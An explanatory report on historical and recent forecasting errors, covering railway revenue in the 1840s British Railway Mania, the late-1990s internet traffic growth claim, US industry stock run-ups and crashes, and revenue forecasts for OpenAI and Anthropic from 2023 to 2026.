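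Measured as log errors, the revenue shortfall contributes −0.43, the extra building cost −0.41 and the higher expenses −0.18. Even if revenue had matched the forecast, the return would have been only 3.8%. People in the business expected some of the cost error, because engineers routinely left predictable expenses out of their estimates.

Investors hoped for much more than the traffic takers promised. A few successful lines paid dividends of 10%, and shareholders came to hope for the same elsewhere. Enthusiasts talked of building at a pace that would have brought total investment to about £400 million by the end of 1850. Odlyzko calculates that a 10% return on that, or £40 million, would have required revenue of £60 million a year if expenses took a third of revenue. The railways' revenue in 1845 was £6.1 million. Nobody at the time published £60 million as a forecast, and investors would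 probably have settled for less. But even the lines approved by August 1846 required at least £200 million of capital and therefore, on the same assumptions, revenue of £30 million a year.

Odlyzko's main argument is that investors could have checked these hopes against a national total. Coaches were taxed by capacity, and a well-known reference book used the tax records to estimate coach travel in 1834 at 358 million passenger-miles. Doubling this and charging two pence a mile gives about £6 million a year from passengers. Goods traffic, at its 1845 ratio to passenger traffic, would add about £3 million. The traffic takers' own method therefore gives about £9 million for the whole country, but their estimates for individual lines implied at least £24 million. He suspects that competing lines counted the same passengers several times.

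The argument shows that the estimates were inconsistent, but £9 million would also have been a poor forecast. Revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, even though the network was smaller than Parliament had approved, because the economy grew and goods traffic grew even faster. The traffic takers' method allowed for a single jump in traffic when a line opened but no growth afterwards.

The simpler rule of extending recent growth would have done better than any of these. The government began collecting full railway statistics in 1843, and revenue rose by about 16% a year over the next two years. At that rate, revenue would have reached £13.1 million in 1850.

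| Forecast of yearly revenue | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six lines, estimated in 1836 for 1843 | £1.05 million | £0.84 million | −0.22 |
| New lines open by 1850, at the traffic takers' ratio | £9.1 million | £6 million at most | −0.42 or worse |
| All lines, implied by investors' hopes, for 1852 | £60 million | £15.0 million | −1.39 |
| All lines, from coach travel, for 1851 | £9 million | £14.4 million | +0.47 |
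| All lines, at the growth rate of 1843–45, for 1850 | £13.1 million | £12.7 million | −0.03 |

Two years is a short record to extrapolate from, and the near-perfect result was partly luck. Even an accurate revenue forecast would not have protected a shareholder who looked only at revenue. Between 1845 and 1850 revenue doubled, but the capital invested in railways rose 2.8-fold, so revenue fell from 6.9% of capital to 5.2%.

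### Delusion or short sight?

Campbell's index of 22 large non-railway companies, including banks, insurers and canals, peaked far lower than the railway index during the Mania and then barely moved. It stood at 1,158 when railway shares peaked and 1,126 at the end of 1850. If investors had begun demanding higher returns on shares in general, these companies' shares would have fallen too. The fall in railway shares therefore probably had a cause specific to railways, and the collapse in railway dividends is the obvious candidate.

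Campbell used weekly share prices from 1843 to 1850 to test how much of the change in dividends investors had foreseen. When a railway's dividend yield was 10% lower than usual for that company, so that its shares were expensive, its dividend grew about 9% faster over the next year and 2% faster the year after. In the fourth and fifth years, a low yield was instead followed by slower dividend growth. Share prices also peaked almost two years before dividends did. Investors therefore seem to have anticipated the dividend changes of the next two years but not the later ones.

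He then compared railways with other companies in each of the 417 weeks, allowing for size and risk. Railway shares were significantly too expensive in 80 of those weeks based on current dividends alone, in none when he also allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, and in 41 when he allowed for six years of growth. He concludes that investors valued railways by the same standards as other companies and made mistakes because they could not see far enough ahead.

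That finding is weaker than it sounds. Each weekly comparison covers only about 40 companies, so the test could easily miss moderate overpricing. It also leaves out companies that paid no dividend, including the new lines that absorbed most of the money. Campbell shows that investors valued these lines less highly than established ones relative to the capital paid in, but not whether the lower price was low enough. Two good years of dividends add very little to a share's value, so investors who paid high prices in 1845 must have believed that the higher dividends would last.

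The two accounts differ most on whether investors could have known better. Campbell points out that the first reports of potato blight appeared in September 1845, only weeks before railway shares fell sharply, and that nobody could have foreseen how severe the financial crisis of 1847 would be. Most railways had paid dividends for a few years at most. *The Times* and *The Economist* were sceptical, while the railway papers were enthusiastic. Some companies had also used misleading accounts to inflate their dividends, and this became public only in 1849.

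These points help explain the boom and the first fall, which took 18% off the railway index by the end of November 1845, but they explain the next few years less well. By August 1846 anyone could add up the mileage that Parliament had approved. In October the science writer Dionysius Lardner did so in the *Edinburgh Review*, a leading political journal. He calculated that for 9,000 miles of railway to earn even a 5% return, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Yet railway shares held steady through 1846 and began their long decline only in January 1847, losing almost half their remaining value by the end of 1850. This evidence supports Campbell's explanation better for the period before mid-1846 and Odlyzko's better for the period after it.

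Inexperience doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner used records of individual investors and found that very few were naive. Railway insiders invested substantial sums of their own money but did no better than other experienced investors. If the people who ran railways could not pick the profitable lines, a realistic estimate of total demand would probably have helped investors more than better information about individual companies.

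A committee of York and North Midland shareholders later calculated what different parts of their network earned. Odlyzko cites 4.15% for the lines approved in 1845 and Campbell cites 0.6%, but they agree that older lines earned 7% or more and that lines approved in 1846 earned less than 0.1%. The company's past profits were real but a poor guide to what new lines would earn.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

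In the internet boom of the late 1990s, the equivalent of the traffic takers' estimates was a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or every three or four months. The claim became associated mainly with WorldCom, an American telecoms company that owned UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers. Telecoms companies had to decide several years ahead how much fibre-optic cable to lay. If traffic doubled every 100 days, it would grow 12.5-fold in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three, compared with eightfold in three years if it doubled annually.

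The claim had once been roughly true. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic on the public internet in the United States grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, which is tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Before and after those two years, it grew by about 100% a year. A US Commerce Department report from the period still gave the growth rate as 1,000% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko traced that figure to a company's report whose data ended in 1996.

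Carriers kept their traffic figures private, so Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at the telephone company AT&T, had to estimate the total. Carriers exchanged traffic with each other at public meeting points, which published statistics and handled about 1,200 terabytes a month in December 1997 (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all long-distance traffic stayed within one carrier's network and that 40% of the rest passed through private connections. The public points would then have handled 30% of long-distance traffic, for a total of 4,000 terabytes a month.

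They checked this in two other ways. The first used MCI, which carried an estimated 20% to 30% of the traffic and reported about 740 terabytes a month. That implies a national total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes. The second used home users to estimate a minimum. About 20 million accounts, each connected for about 25 hours a month and downloading an average of 5,000 bits a second, would generate roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices probably generated at least as much.

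The public meeting points are the weak part of this estimate. When Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they remembered of the period, Young (2010), who had worked on MCI's internet network, replied that they were a poor guide to growth. The meeting points had become congested, and from mid-1997 the largest carriers preferred to connect to each other directly, so growth measured there would be too low. MCI's own figures avoid this problem. Its network carried 250 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and 740 at the end of 1997, growth of about 106% a year. If its traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have reached about 11,000 terabytes a month.

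Coffman and Odlyzko also forecast that data would overtake voice calls on American long-distance networks around 2002 if internet traffic kept doubling each year. They put long-distance voice traffic at about 40,000 terabytes a month, growing by 8% a year. Internet traffic was between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, so with annual doubling it alone would catch up between late 2001 and mid-2002.

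By December 2000, American internet backbones, the long-distance lines that join local networks, were carrying an estimated 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month. The cautious forecast, that traffic would double every year, gives 20,000 to 32,000 when applied to the 1997 figures, which is very close to the estimate. Doubling every 100 days, as the popular forecast had it, would have given 5 to 8 million, more than 100 times too high.

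### Why the claim lasted and what it did to investment

The popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months was easy to disprove. In *Internet growth*, an article with data up to February 2001, Odlyzko started with the known traffic at the end of 1994, 15 terabytes a month, and doubled it every three months for six years. By the end of 2000, each of the world's internet users, whom he generously estimated at 500 million, would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

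Senior people in the industry repeated the claim anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that in 1999 data traffic had been doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that the doubling proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. If Crowe had been right, Level 3 could have charged high prices for everything it built.

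According to Odlyzko's summary of engineers' recollections, quoted in Young's reply, those who had worked at large carriers since the early 1990s were sure by the end of the decade that the claim was false. They could see how much traffic other carriers sent them and what equipment suppliers were delivering. Newcomers at small companies were more likely to believe the claim, because their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. An equipment shortage also held traffic back in 1997, and when capacity caught up over the next year, the increase looked like further evidence of explosive demand.

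The engineers who knew that internet traffic wasn't growing tenfold a year mostly kept quiet. Some didn't want to embarrass colleagues in front of outsiders. One carrier, Genuity, feared that if it published lower figures, people would think it was losing customers. Others found the claim useful because requests for more equipment got little scrutiny when traffic was expected to grow tenfold. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met managers of AT&T's internet business, who had been repeating the tenfold figure to customers. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the managers believed the company was losing market share. In fact, total internet traffic was only about doubling each year, and AT&T's share was doubling too. Several managers seemed disappointed by the correction, because a shrinking share had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

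Odlyzko estimates that building long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion. If a carrier built enough capacity for traffic to double every 100 days for two years, but traffic doubled only once a year, the carrier would end up with about 39 times the capacity it needed. Even if traffic kept doubling every year, the lines would take more than five further years to fill, while the carrier paid interest and newer equipment made capacity cheaper.

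Some spare capacity was deliberate, because customers want quick responses and so buy fast connections that sit idle most of the time. Odlyzko found that traffic on the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew by 165%. A half-empty network could be sound engineering, but the investors who had paid for the cables needed customers to rent them.

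In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecoms crash that began in 2000 to investors discovering that the capacity built and under construction greatly exceeded demand. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, closed above 5,000 in March 2000, about five times its level in mid-1995, and fell by 78% by October 2002. Traffic was still roughly doubling each year after the crash began. If that continued, Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years. That would be too late for many of the companies that had laid the cables. In 2010, Odlyzko looked back on unused fibre and bankrupt carriers.

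### Right about use, wrong about returns

Someone who forecast in 1997 that internet traffic would double every year was right, but could still have lost most of their money in telecoms shares. The forecast would have helped a university planning its network or a company planning to sell software online. For an investor, it was useful mainly as a warning, because it showed how much of the planned capacity would go unused.

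In 1846 the merchant and politician James Morrison wrote that British railways might earn yearly profits of £28 million within 20 or 30 years, which he illustrated as a 5% return on £560 million of capital. Railway capital reached £560 million in 1872 and profits reached £28 million in 1875, at a return of a little over 4.5%. The enthusiasts of 1845 were right about the importance of railways, but their hopes implied yearly revenue of £60 million within about six years, and revenue took decades to reach that level. By 1905 it was £109 million.

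Forecasts of use can also be far too low. Odlyzko recalls that in the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey predicted, in a study for AT&T, that the United States would have 800,000 mobile-phone subscribers by 2000. It had more than 100 million, a log error of at least 4.8. Assuming that internet traffic doubled every 100 days produced an error about as large in the opposite direction over three years, but McKinsey was forecasting almost two decades ahead for a service that hardly existed. The forecasters who did well on railway revenue and internet traffic had several years of measurements to start from, and they assumed only that recent growth would continue.

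Experience of an earlier boom was not much help either. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the railway mania of the 1830s, which was also huge and wildly speculative but made money for investors. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but within a few years the new lines were doing well enough that the collapse looked premature. When prices fell again in late 1845, shareholders had good reason to remember that the sceptics had been wrong the last time. Many blamed the new fall on the instalments due on their shares, which would end once the lines were built.

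## Can a crash be forecast? A study of US industries whose share prices doubled

Railway shareholders in 1845 had one earlier boom to learn from, whereas Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) studied 40 in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched US stock-market records from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years, and looked at what happened next.

They were answering a challenge from Eugene Fama, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who doubts that bubbles exist. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable, strong decline. Anyone who believes in bubbles must therefore be able to predict that one will end, and Fama said in 2016 that no statistical test had done so.

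### Forty run-ups and what followed

The study covers 48 industries and ignores any with fewer than ten companies. To count as a run-up, an industry had to return at least 100% over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. An industry that returned 150% while the market returned 60% would not qualify. A further condition on five-year returns excluded most recoveries from slumps. The researchers dated each run-up from the first month that the industry qualified, so they did not use hindsight to choose the date. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after that date.

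| | Run-ups | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| Did not crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

The chance of a crash was 21 in 40, or 53%, yet the average return was unremarkable because the gains in the other 19 cases offset the losses:

(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) / 40 = −0.2%

An investor who put the same amount into each of the 40 industries would have roughly broken even after two years. A company that planned to raise money by selling shares during those two years would care much more about the 53% of industries that crashed.

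Greenwood and colleagues concluded that Fama was right about average returns, since the industries did as well as the market over the two years after a run-up. But the market itself did badly in those periods. The average industry returned 10% less than the risk-free interest rate over those two years, whereas across the whole record the average industry beat that rate by 21%. The −10% was not statistically different from zero. But it was 31 percentage points below the usual figure, a gap nearly three times the standard error that the researchers' figures imply, so returns after run-ups do look unusually low in absolute terms.

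Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, found a similar split in data up to 2024. After an industry's shares had doubled in a single year, its returns the next year were well below normal, but its returns relative to the market were not.

### Bigger run-ups, more crashes

In a typical two-year period, a US industry had a 14% chance of a crash. The chance rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

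| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | Crashed within two years | Beat the risk-free rate by 40% or more over two years | Crashed, outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 67% |

The 80% in the bottom row means 12 crashes out of 15. If those cases were independent, the true chance could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 93%. The uncertainty is greater than that because several industries often boomed together. Four of the 40 run-ups belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s and another four to the late 1920s. The last column covers 31 countries between 1987 and 2012, where the usual chance of a crash was 24%. It supports the US result, although many of those booms happened in several countries at once.

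Volatile industries crash more often even when they are not overpriced, so volatility could explain why crashes are more common after run-ups. Greenwood and colleagues found that allowing for past volatility weakened the link between run-ups and crashes only slightly, and that further large gains did not become more common as run-ups got bigger. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler disagree, because in their data both large losses and large further gains relative to the market were more likely after a one-year doubling. They attribute both to volatility. If they are right, a run-up is a sign of a wider range of possible outcomes, not of prices that are too high.

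### Telling the crashes apart

The researchers then compared the 21 run-ups that crashed with the 19 that did not, using only what an investor could have known at the time. In the industries that later crashed, volatility had risen over the previous year by an average of 9 places in a ranking from 0 to 100, while in the others it had fallen by 3 places. In the industries that crashed, 34% of companies had recently issued a substantial number of new shares, compared with 22% in the others.

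Acceleration, the two-year return minus the first year's return, was the clearest sign of a crash. An industry that gains 20% in the first year and 120% over both years has an acceleration of 100 points. One that gains 100% in the first year and 10% in the second also returns 120% overall, but its acceleration is 20 points. Acceleration averaged 123 points for the industries that crashed and 91 for the rest.

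Sales growth was almost no help in predicting which industries' shares would crash. It was high both in the industries that crashed and in those that didn't, and the small difference between them could easily have been chance. Heavy trading, which many people associate with bubbles, was no better a predictor.

With 11 features and only 40 cases, some apparent signs will be flukes. Even if none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. Under the strictest correction for this, only acceleration remained significant in the US data. Under a milder correction, six features remained significant, including the rise in volatility and the new share issues. Acceleration also remained significant under the strict correction in the international data, which makes it the most credible sign.

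### The peak

In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose by another 30% on average before peaking about six months after the industry first qualified. The cases varied widely. Coal shares qualified in June 2008 and fell at once, while computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999 and gained another 113% over 17 months. Two years after qualifying, hardware shares were 32% below their March 1999 price, so an investor who had bet against them that month was eventually right, but only after that rise.

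Investors who buy before a crash do not always lose money. Shares in precious-metal companies met the study's criteria in December 1979, rose by 108% over the next nine months and then crashed, but two years after meeting the criteria they were still 9% higher.

An observer could therefore have known that the risk of a crash over the next two years was almost four times its usual level, but not when the crash would begin. Nine of the 21 crashes began within three months of the signal, while four industries took a year or more to peak. Greenwood and colleagues found it almost impossible to profit from the warning over one year. Over two years or more, investors who sold when a run-up also showed some of the other signs would have done better than those who kept their shares. This test somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers already knew which signs had worked.

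### Why a count of national markets looks so different

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, counted booms in more than 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014 and concluded that bubbles are rare. A market doubled within a calendar year 72 times. In the following year, three of those markets halved (Argentina, Austria and Poland) and six doubled again. Five years after the boom, about 15% were at less than half their end-of-boom level, and 27% had at least doubled again. Markets doubled over three years in 460 cases, and only 10% of those had halved five years later.

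The difference from the 53% is partly due to what each study counts. A national market contains many industries, so a collapse in one may barely affect the whole market. Goetzmann also included rebounds from slumps, such as the US boom of 1935, and used a stricter definition of a crash. Suppose an index doubles from 100 to 200, climbs to 260 and then falls to 140. Greenwood and colleagues would count this as a crash because the index has lost 46% from its peak. Goetzmann would not, because he measured the fall from the doubled level, and 140 is only 30% below 200.

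Both studies found that a crash is more likely after a boom. In Goetzmann's data, the chance that a market would halve over five years was about 6% for all markets, 10% for those that had doubled in three years and 15% for those that had doubled in one year. The risk after a boom was still low, but 1.7 to 2.4 times as high as usual.

A single country's records contain too few booms to support many firm conclusions. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler found only 65 months since 1792 in which the US market had doubled over the previous three years. Within the next five years, the market doubled again after 7 of those months and lost the whole gain after 10. Many of the 65 months belong to the same few booms, so the 7 and the 10 may each represent only one or two events.

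### Could a rational market produce a bubble?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which fully rational investors produce a boom and then a crash, so a crash need not mean that investors were foolish. In the model, a new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from their results. If the technology looks good enough to justify the cost and the risk, the whole economy adopts it.

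Uncertainty about growth makes the small companies' shares more valuable at first. If profits have an equal chance of growing at 0% or 10% a year, they will be 1.8 times as large on average after ten years, compared with 1.6 times if growth is certain to be 5%. Investors can ignore the risk while these companies are a tiny part of their wealth. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, a disappointment would make everyone poorer at the same time, so investors require a higher return. In terms of the Campbell–Shiller identity, good cash-flow news raises the price early, and bad discount-rate news lowers it later.

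Pástor and Veronesi calculated the size of the second effect for a technology that only just qualifies for adoption:

price if adopted ÷ price if not adopted = exp(−γA²σ²)

Here γ measures investors' dislike of risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain, and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain compounds. With γ at 4, A at 10 and σ at 3 percentage points, the price is 30% lower if the economy adopts the technology, even though expected profits are almost the same.

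In 50,000 simulations of the model, the economy adopted the technology about 2% of the time. In those runs, the new companies' shares typically rose and then fell relative to the book value of their assets. Investors in the model never expected a fall, because they could not know which technology would take over. Historians know which technologies succeeded, and those who study only railways and the internet are selecting cases like that 2%. The bubble in the model is therefore visible only in hindsight, and no investor could have profited from predicting it.

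Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and settings and found that share prices rise and then fall only in a simplified version, where the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the discount rate jumps. When companies can adopt at any time, good news brings adoption gradually closer, the discount rate rises slowly, and share prices climb throughout.

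The dot-com crash does not fit the model well either. Under the model, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of expensive Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices. Their objections suggest that the model is a weak explanation of crashes. The point about hindsight still holds, because people remember the technologies that succeeded whichever theory of prices is correct.

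### Applications to AI shares

Gutierrez and Ready also looked at the companies held by five AI investment funds. From October 2022 to December 2025, those companies' share prices and profitability rose together, although AI was already spreading through the economy. They concluded that if an AI bubble bursts, the spread of the technology is unlikely to be the cause.

*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), a column based on Pástor and Veronesi's work, predicted that AI companies' multiples would fall as the technology's economic importance became clearer. It gave no date and did not say whether the boom would end badly. Multiples can fall while share prices rise if profits grow faster than prices.

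In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) used a statistical test for explosive growth, in which a price tends to move further from its starting point at an increasing pace. They adjusted the test so that ordinary swings in volatile shares would cause fewer false alarms. In the current cycle, they found the strongest signs of explosive growth at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They dated an explosive episode in Nvidia's shares to January through August 2024, but the shares rose further after it ended, reaching $147 that November.

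Greenwood applied his own signs to AI shares in a January 2026 interview with the radio reporter Jeff Guo (*Are we in an AI bubble?*, Guo, 2026). He thought the shares were expensive, but less so than shares at the peak of earlier bubbles. Volatility had risen in parts of the market, but companies such as Microsoft and Meta showed little acceleration. He called it an "early bubble" but gave no date or probability, so nobody can score this as a forecast.

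## Forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, 2023 to 2026

People who forecast AI companies' revenue usually name an amount and a date, whereas Greenwood gave no date or probability for a fall in AI shares. Most revenue forecasts concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which together earn most of the money that customers pay for the most advanced AI models.

Neither company published full accounts before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, so most of the record consists of run rates that the companies disclosed or journalists obtained. The 2023 figures below come from AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), and the figures for the end of 2024 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s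 2025 Predictions* (2026). Anthropic's figure for that date and both companies' figures for the summer of 2026 come from You and Bye.

| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion (December) | $0.1 billion (September) |
| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Summer 2026 | over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
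| September 2026 | $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | – | $81 billion |

By You and Bye's count, the combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 to about $30 billion, and reached about $105 billion by August 2026.

### What counts as revenue

OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 was $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on how the company counted sales through cloud partners. News outlets reported the higher figure in September. A month later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion came from an attempt to give investors a number they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion.

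Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20 (an invented figure). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI, for certain partner sales, records $80 of revenue and no expense. Both companies keep $80, but Anthropic's revenue looks 25% higher. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

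The gap between $50 billion and $70 billion is a log error of 0.34, enough to turn a good forecast into a poor one. It also affects how accurate a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears. In December 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was about twice Anthropic's, Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic would have more revenue than OpenAI within a year, according to Fortune (2026). On the companies' usual figures, Anthropic was far ahead by August. If OpenAI's partner sales are counted the way Anthropic counts its own, the two companies were almost level in September, at $70 billion and $71 billion.

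Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income. Willison (2026) quoted this formula in May from a Reuters columnist with an unnamed source, and Anthropic's filing later confirmed it. One busy month can raise the run rate a lot, because every extra $100 million of usage-based sales in those four weeks adds $1.3 billion.

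Anthropic's run rate can be checked against its recognised revenue. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, put revenue for the September quarter at $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace. The run rate on the last day of the quarter was about $71 billion. That is 5% higher, about what one would expect when revenue rises during a quarter, so the run rate was a fair measure of current sales.

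The run rate is a poor guide to a calendar year's revenue, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months. If the last quarter ran at October's pace, the year's total would be about $53 billion. The $81 billion is also not guaranteed income, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company cautions that nobody outside it has verified the figure and that holidays can affect it.

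Counting the revenue of a whole industry is much harder. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compared four estimates of "the AI market" in 2025, from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, the market researchers IDC and Gartner, and Dubach himself, who added up suppliers' run rates.

| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Spending that US companies themselves classify as generative AI |
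| Sum for 68 suppliers | $100–135 billion | Revenue and run rates that suppliers disclose, plus some estimates |
| IDC | $307 billion | Hardware, software and services sold together as business AI products |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | The full price of anything sold with an AI feature |

Gartner's total includes the full price of a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter, while IDC's excludes it. Dubach tried to get from the largest estimate to the smallest by removing one category at a time. To reach IDC's figure, he subtracted $389 billion of devices, about $200 billion of services, $268 billion of servers and $232 billion of other software and equipment. These categories total $1,089 billion, which leaves about $80 billion of the $1,171 billion gap unexplained. He then removed resellers' margins and consulting to reach the suppliers' own revenue, followed by the less reliable claims, sales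 outside the United States and older kinds of AI.

The growth rate also depends on the definition. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.52 trillion of worldwide AI spending for the year, up 44%. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast $64 billion of spending on AI models and platforms, up 63%. Neither rate would have helped forecast the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined run rate had already grown 3.5-fold by August. The largest estimate for 2025 is 40 times the smallest, a log difference of 3.7, which is several times any recorded error in forecasts of the two companies' revenue. A forecast of "AI revenue" is almost impossible to score unless it specifies whose revenue it means.

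### What the companies planned

Anthropic's projection for 2024 was about right. It expected a run rate of $1 billion by the end of the year and reached between $0.9 billion and $1 billion, depending on the estimate.

In September 2024, OpenAI projected total revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. It began 2025 with a run rate of about $5.5 billion. To meet the projection, the run rate would have to reach about $18 billion by December if it rose by the same dollar amount each month, or about $21 billion if it rose by the same percentage. The actual December run rate was about $20 billion, so OpenAI's projection was close to right 15 months ahead.

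Both companies expected growth to slow in 2026. According to Epoch AI, reports to investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth and Anthropic was projecting growth of fourfold or less. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) cites an October 2025 Reuters report that Anthropic aimed to nearly triple its run rate. Based on run rates at the end of 2025, these plans imply a run rate of at most $44 billion for OpenAI and between $27 billion and $36 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI had passed $44 billion by September, and Anthropic had reached more than twice the $36 billion by the end of October.

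A company has good reason to budget for revenue it is fairly sure of reaching, rather than the revenue it thinks most likely, because it commits to spending based on that figure and its managers look better when they beat a target than when they miss it. This may explain some caution, but it hardly explains why Anthropic's plan was too low by a factor of two or three.

The companies' forecasts of their own revenue were much more accurate over a few months. Around the start of June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter ending that month. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, a log error of 0.06. Most of the quarter was already over, so its revenue was easy to forecast.

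Anthropic's profit was harder to predict than its revenue, even at this range. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the same quarter. It made $974 million, 74% more. Profit is the small difference between revenue and costs, which are both large, so a 6% error in a revenue forecast can produce a much larger percentage error in a profit forecast. In the following quarter, revenue rose by 47%, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

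### What outsiders forecast

The largest set of outside forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people filled in the survey, and 317 of them forecast the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

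Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts of scores on tests of AI ability were mostly accurate. For a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, they expected a best score of 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. But they badly underestimated how much customers would pay for the models.

The forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Of the 111 who gave a range they were 80% confident in, only 58% gave one that contained the outcome. On the five tests of AI ability, the share was between 70% and 87%.

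Epoch AI looked for reasons in respondents' written explanations. Some respondents might have confused a run rate with revenue for the year, but of 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to run rates and only two to the full year. A bigger problem was that the starting figure was out of date. AI Digest had given respondents the latest numbers it could find, which totaled $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's dated from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

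If respondents multiplied the old figure by a year's growth, about half of their log error would have come from the outdated starting point, which accounts for ln(6.4/4.7), or 0.31. The remaining 0.33 would have come from underestimating growth, which they expected to be 3.4-fold but was 4.75-fold.

But AI Digest had given respondents a better number in its notes to the question. It mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 and pointed out that the run rate at the end of the year would have to be higher. By the calculation above, OpenAI's run rate alone would have to be $18–21 billion. The median respondent expected less than that from all three companies together, and so apparently either discounted OpenAI's projection heavily or didn't convert it to a year-end run rate.

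Small groups on the forecasting website Metaculus also underestimated revenue. In December 2024, seven people answered the same question, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), with a median of $15.7 billion and a middle half from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. In February 2025, nine people answered a version run by a Harvard student group, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), with a median of $18.2 billion and a middle half from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The outcome was above both ranges.

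*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did better. It depicts a fictional leading company whose run rate reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025. The group later compared this with OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. When it graded the whole scenario, it found that measures such as test scores, computing power and the usefulness of AI to researchers were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was one of the few quantities ahead of schedule.

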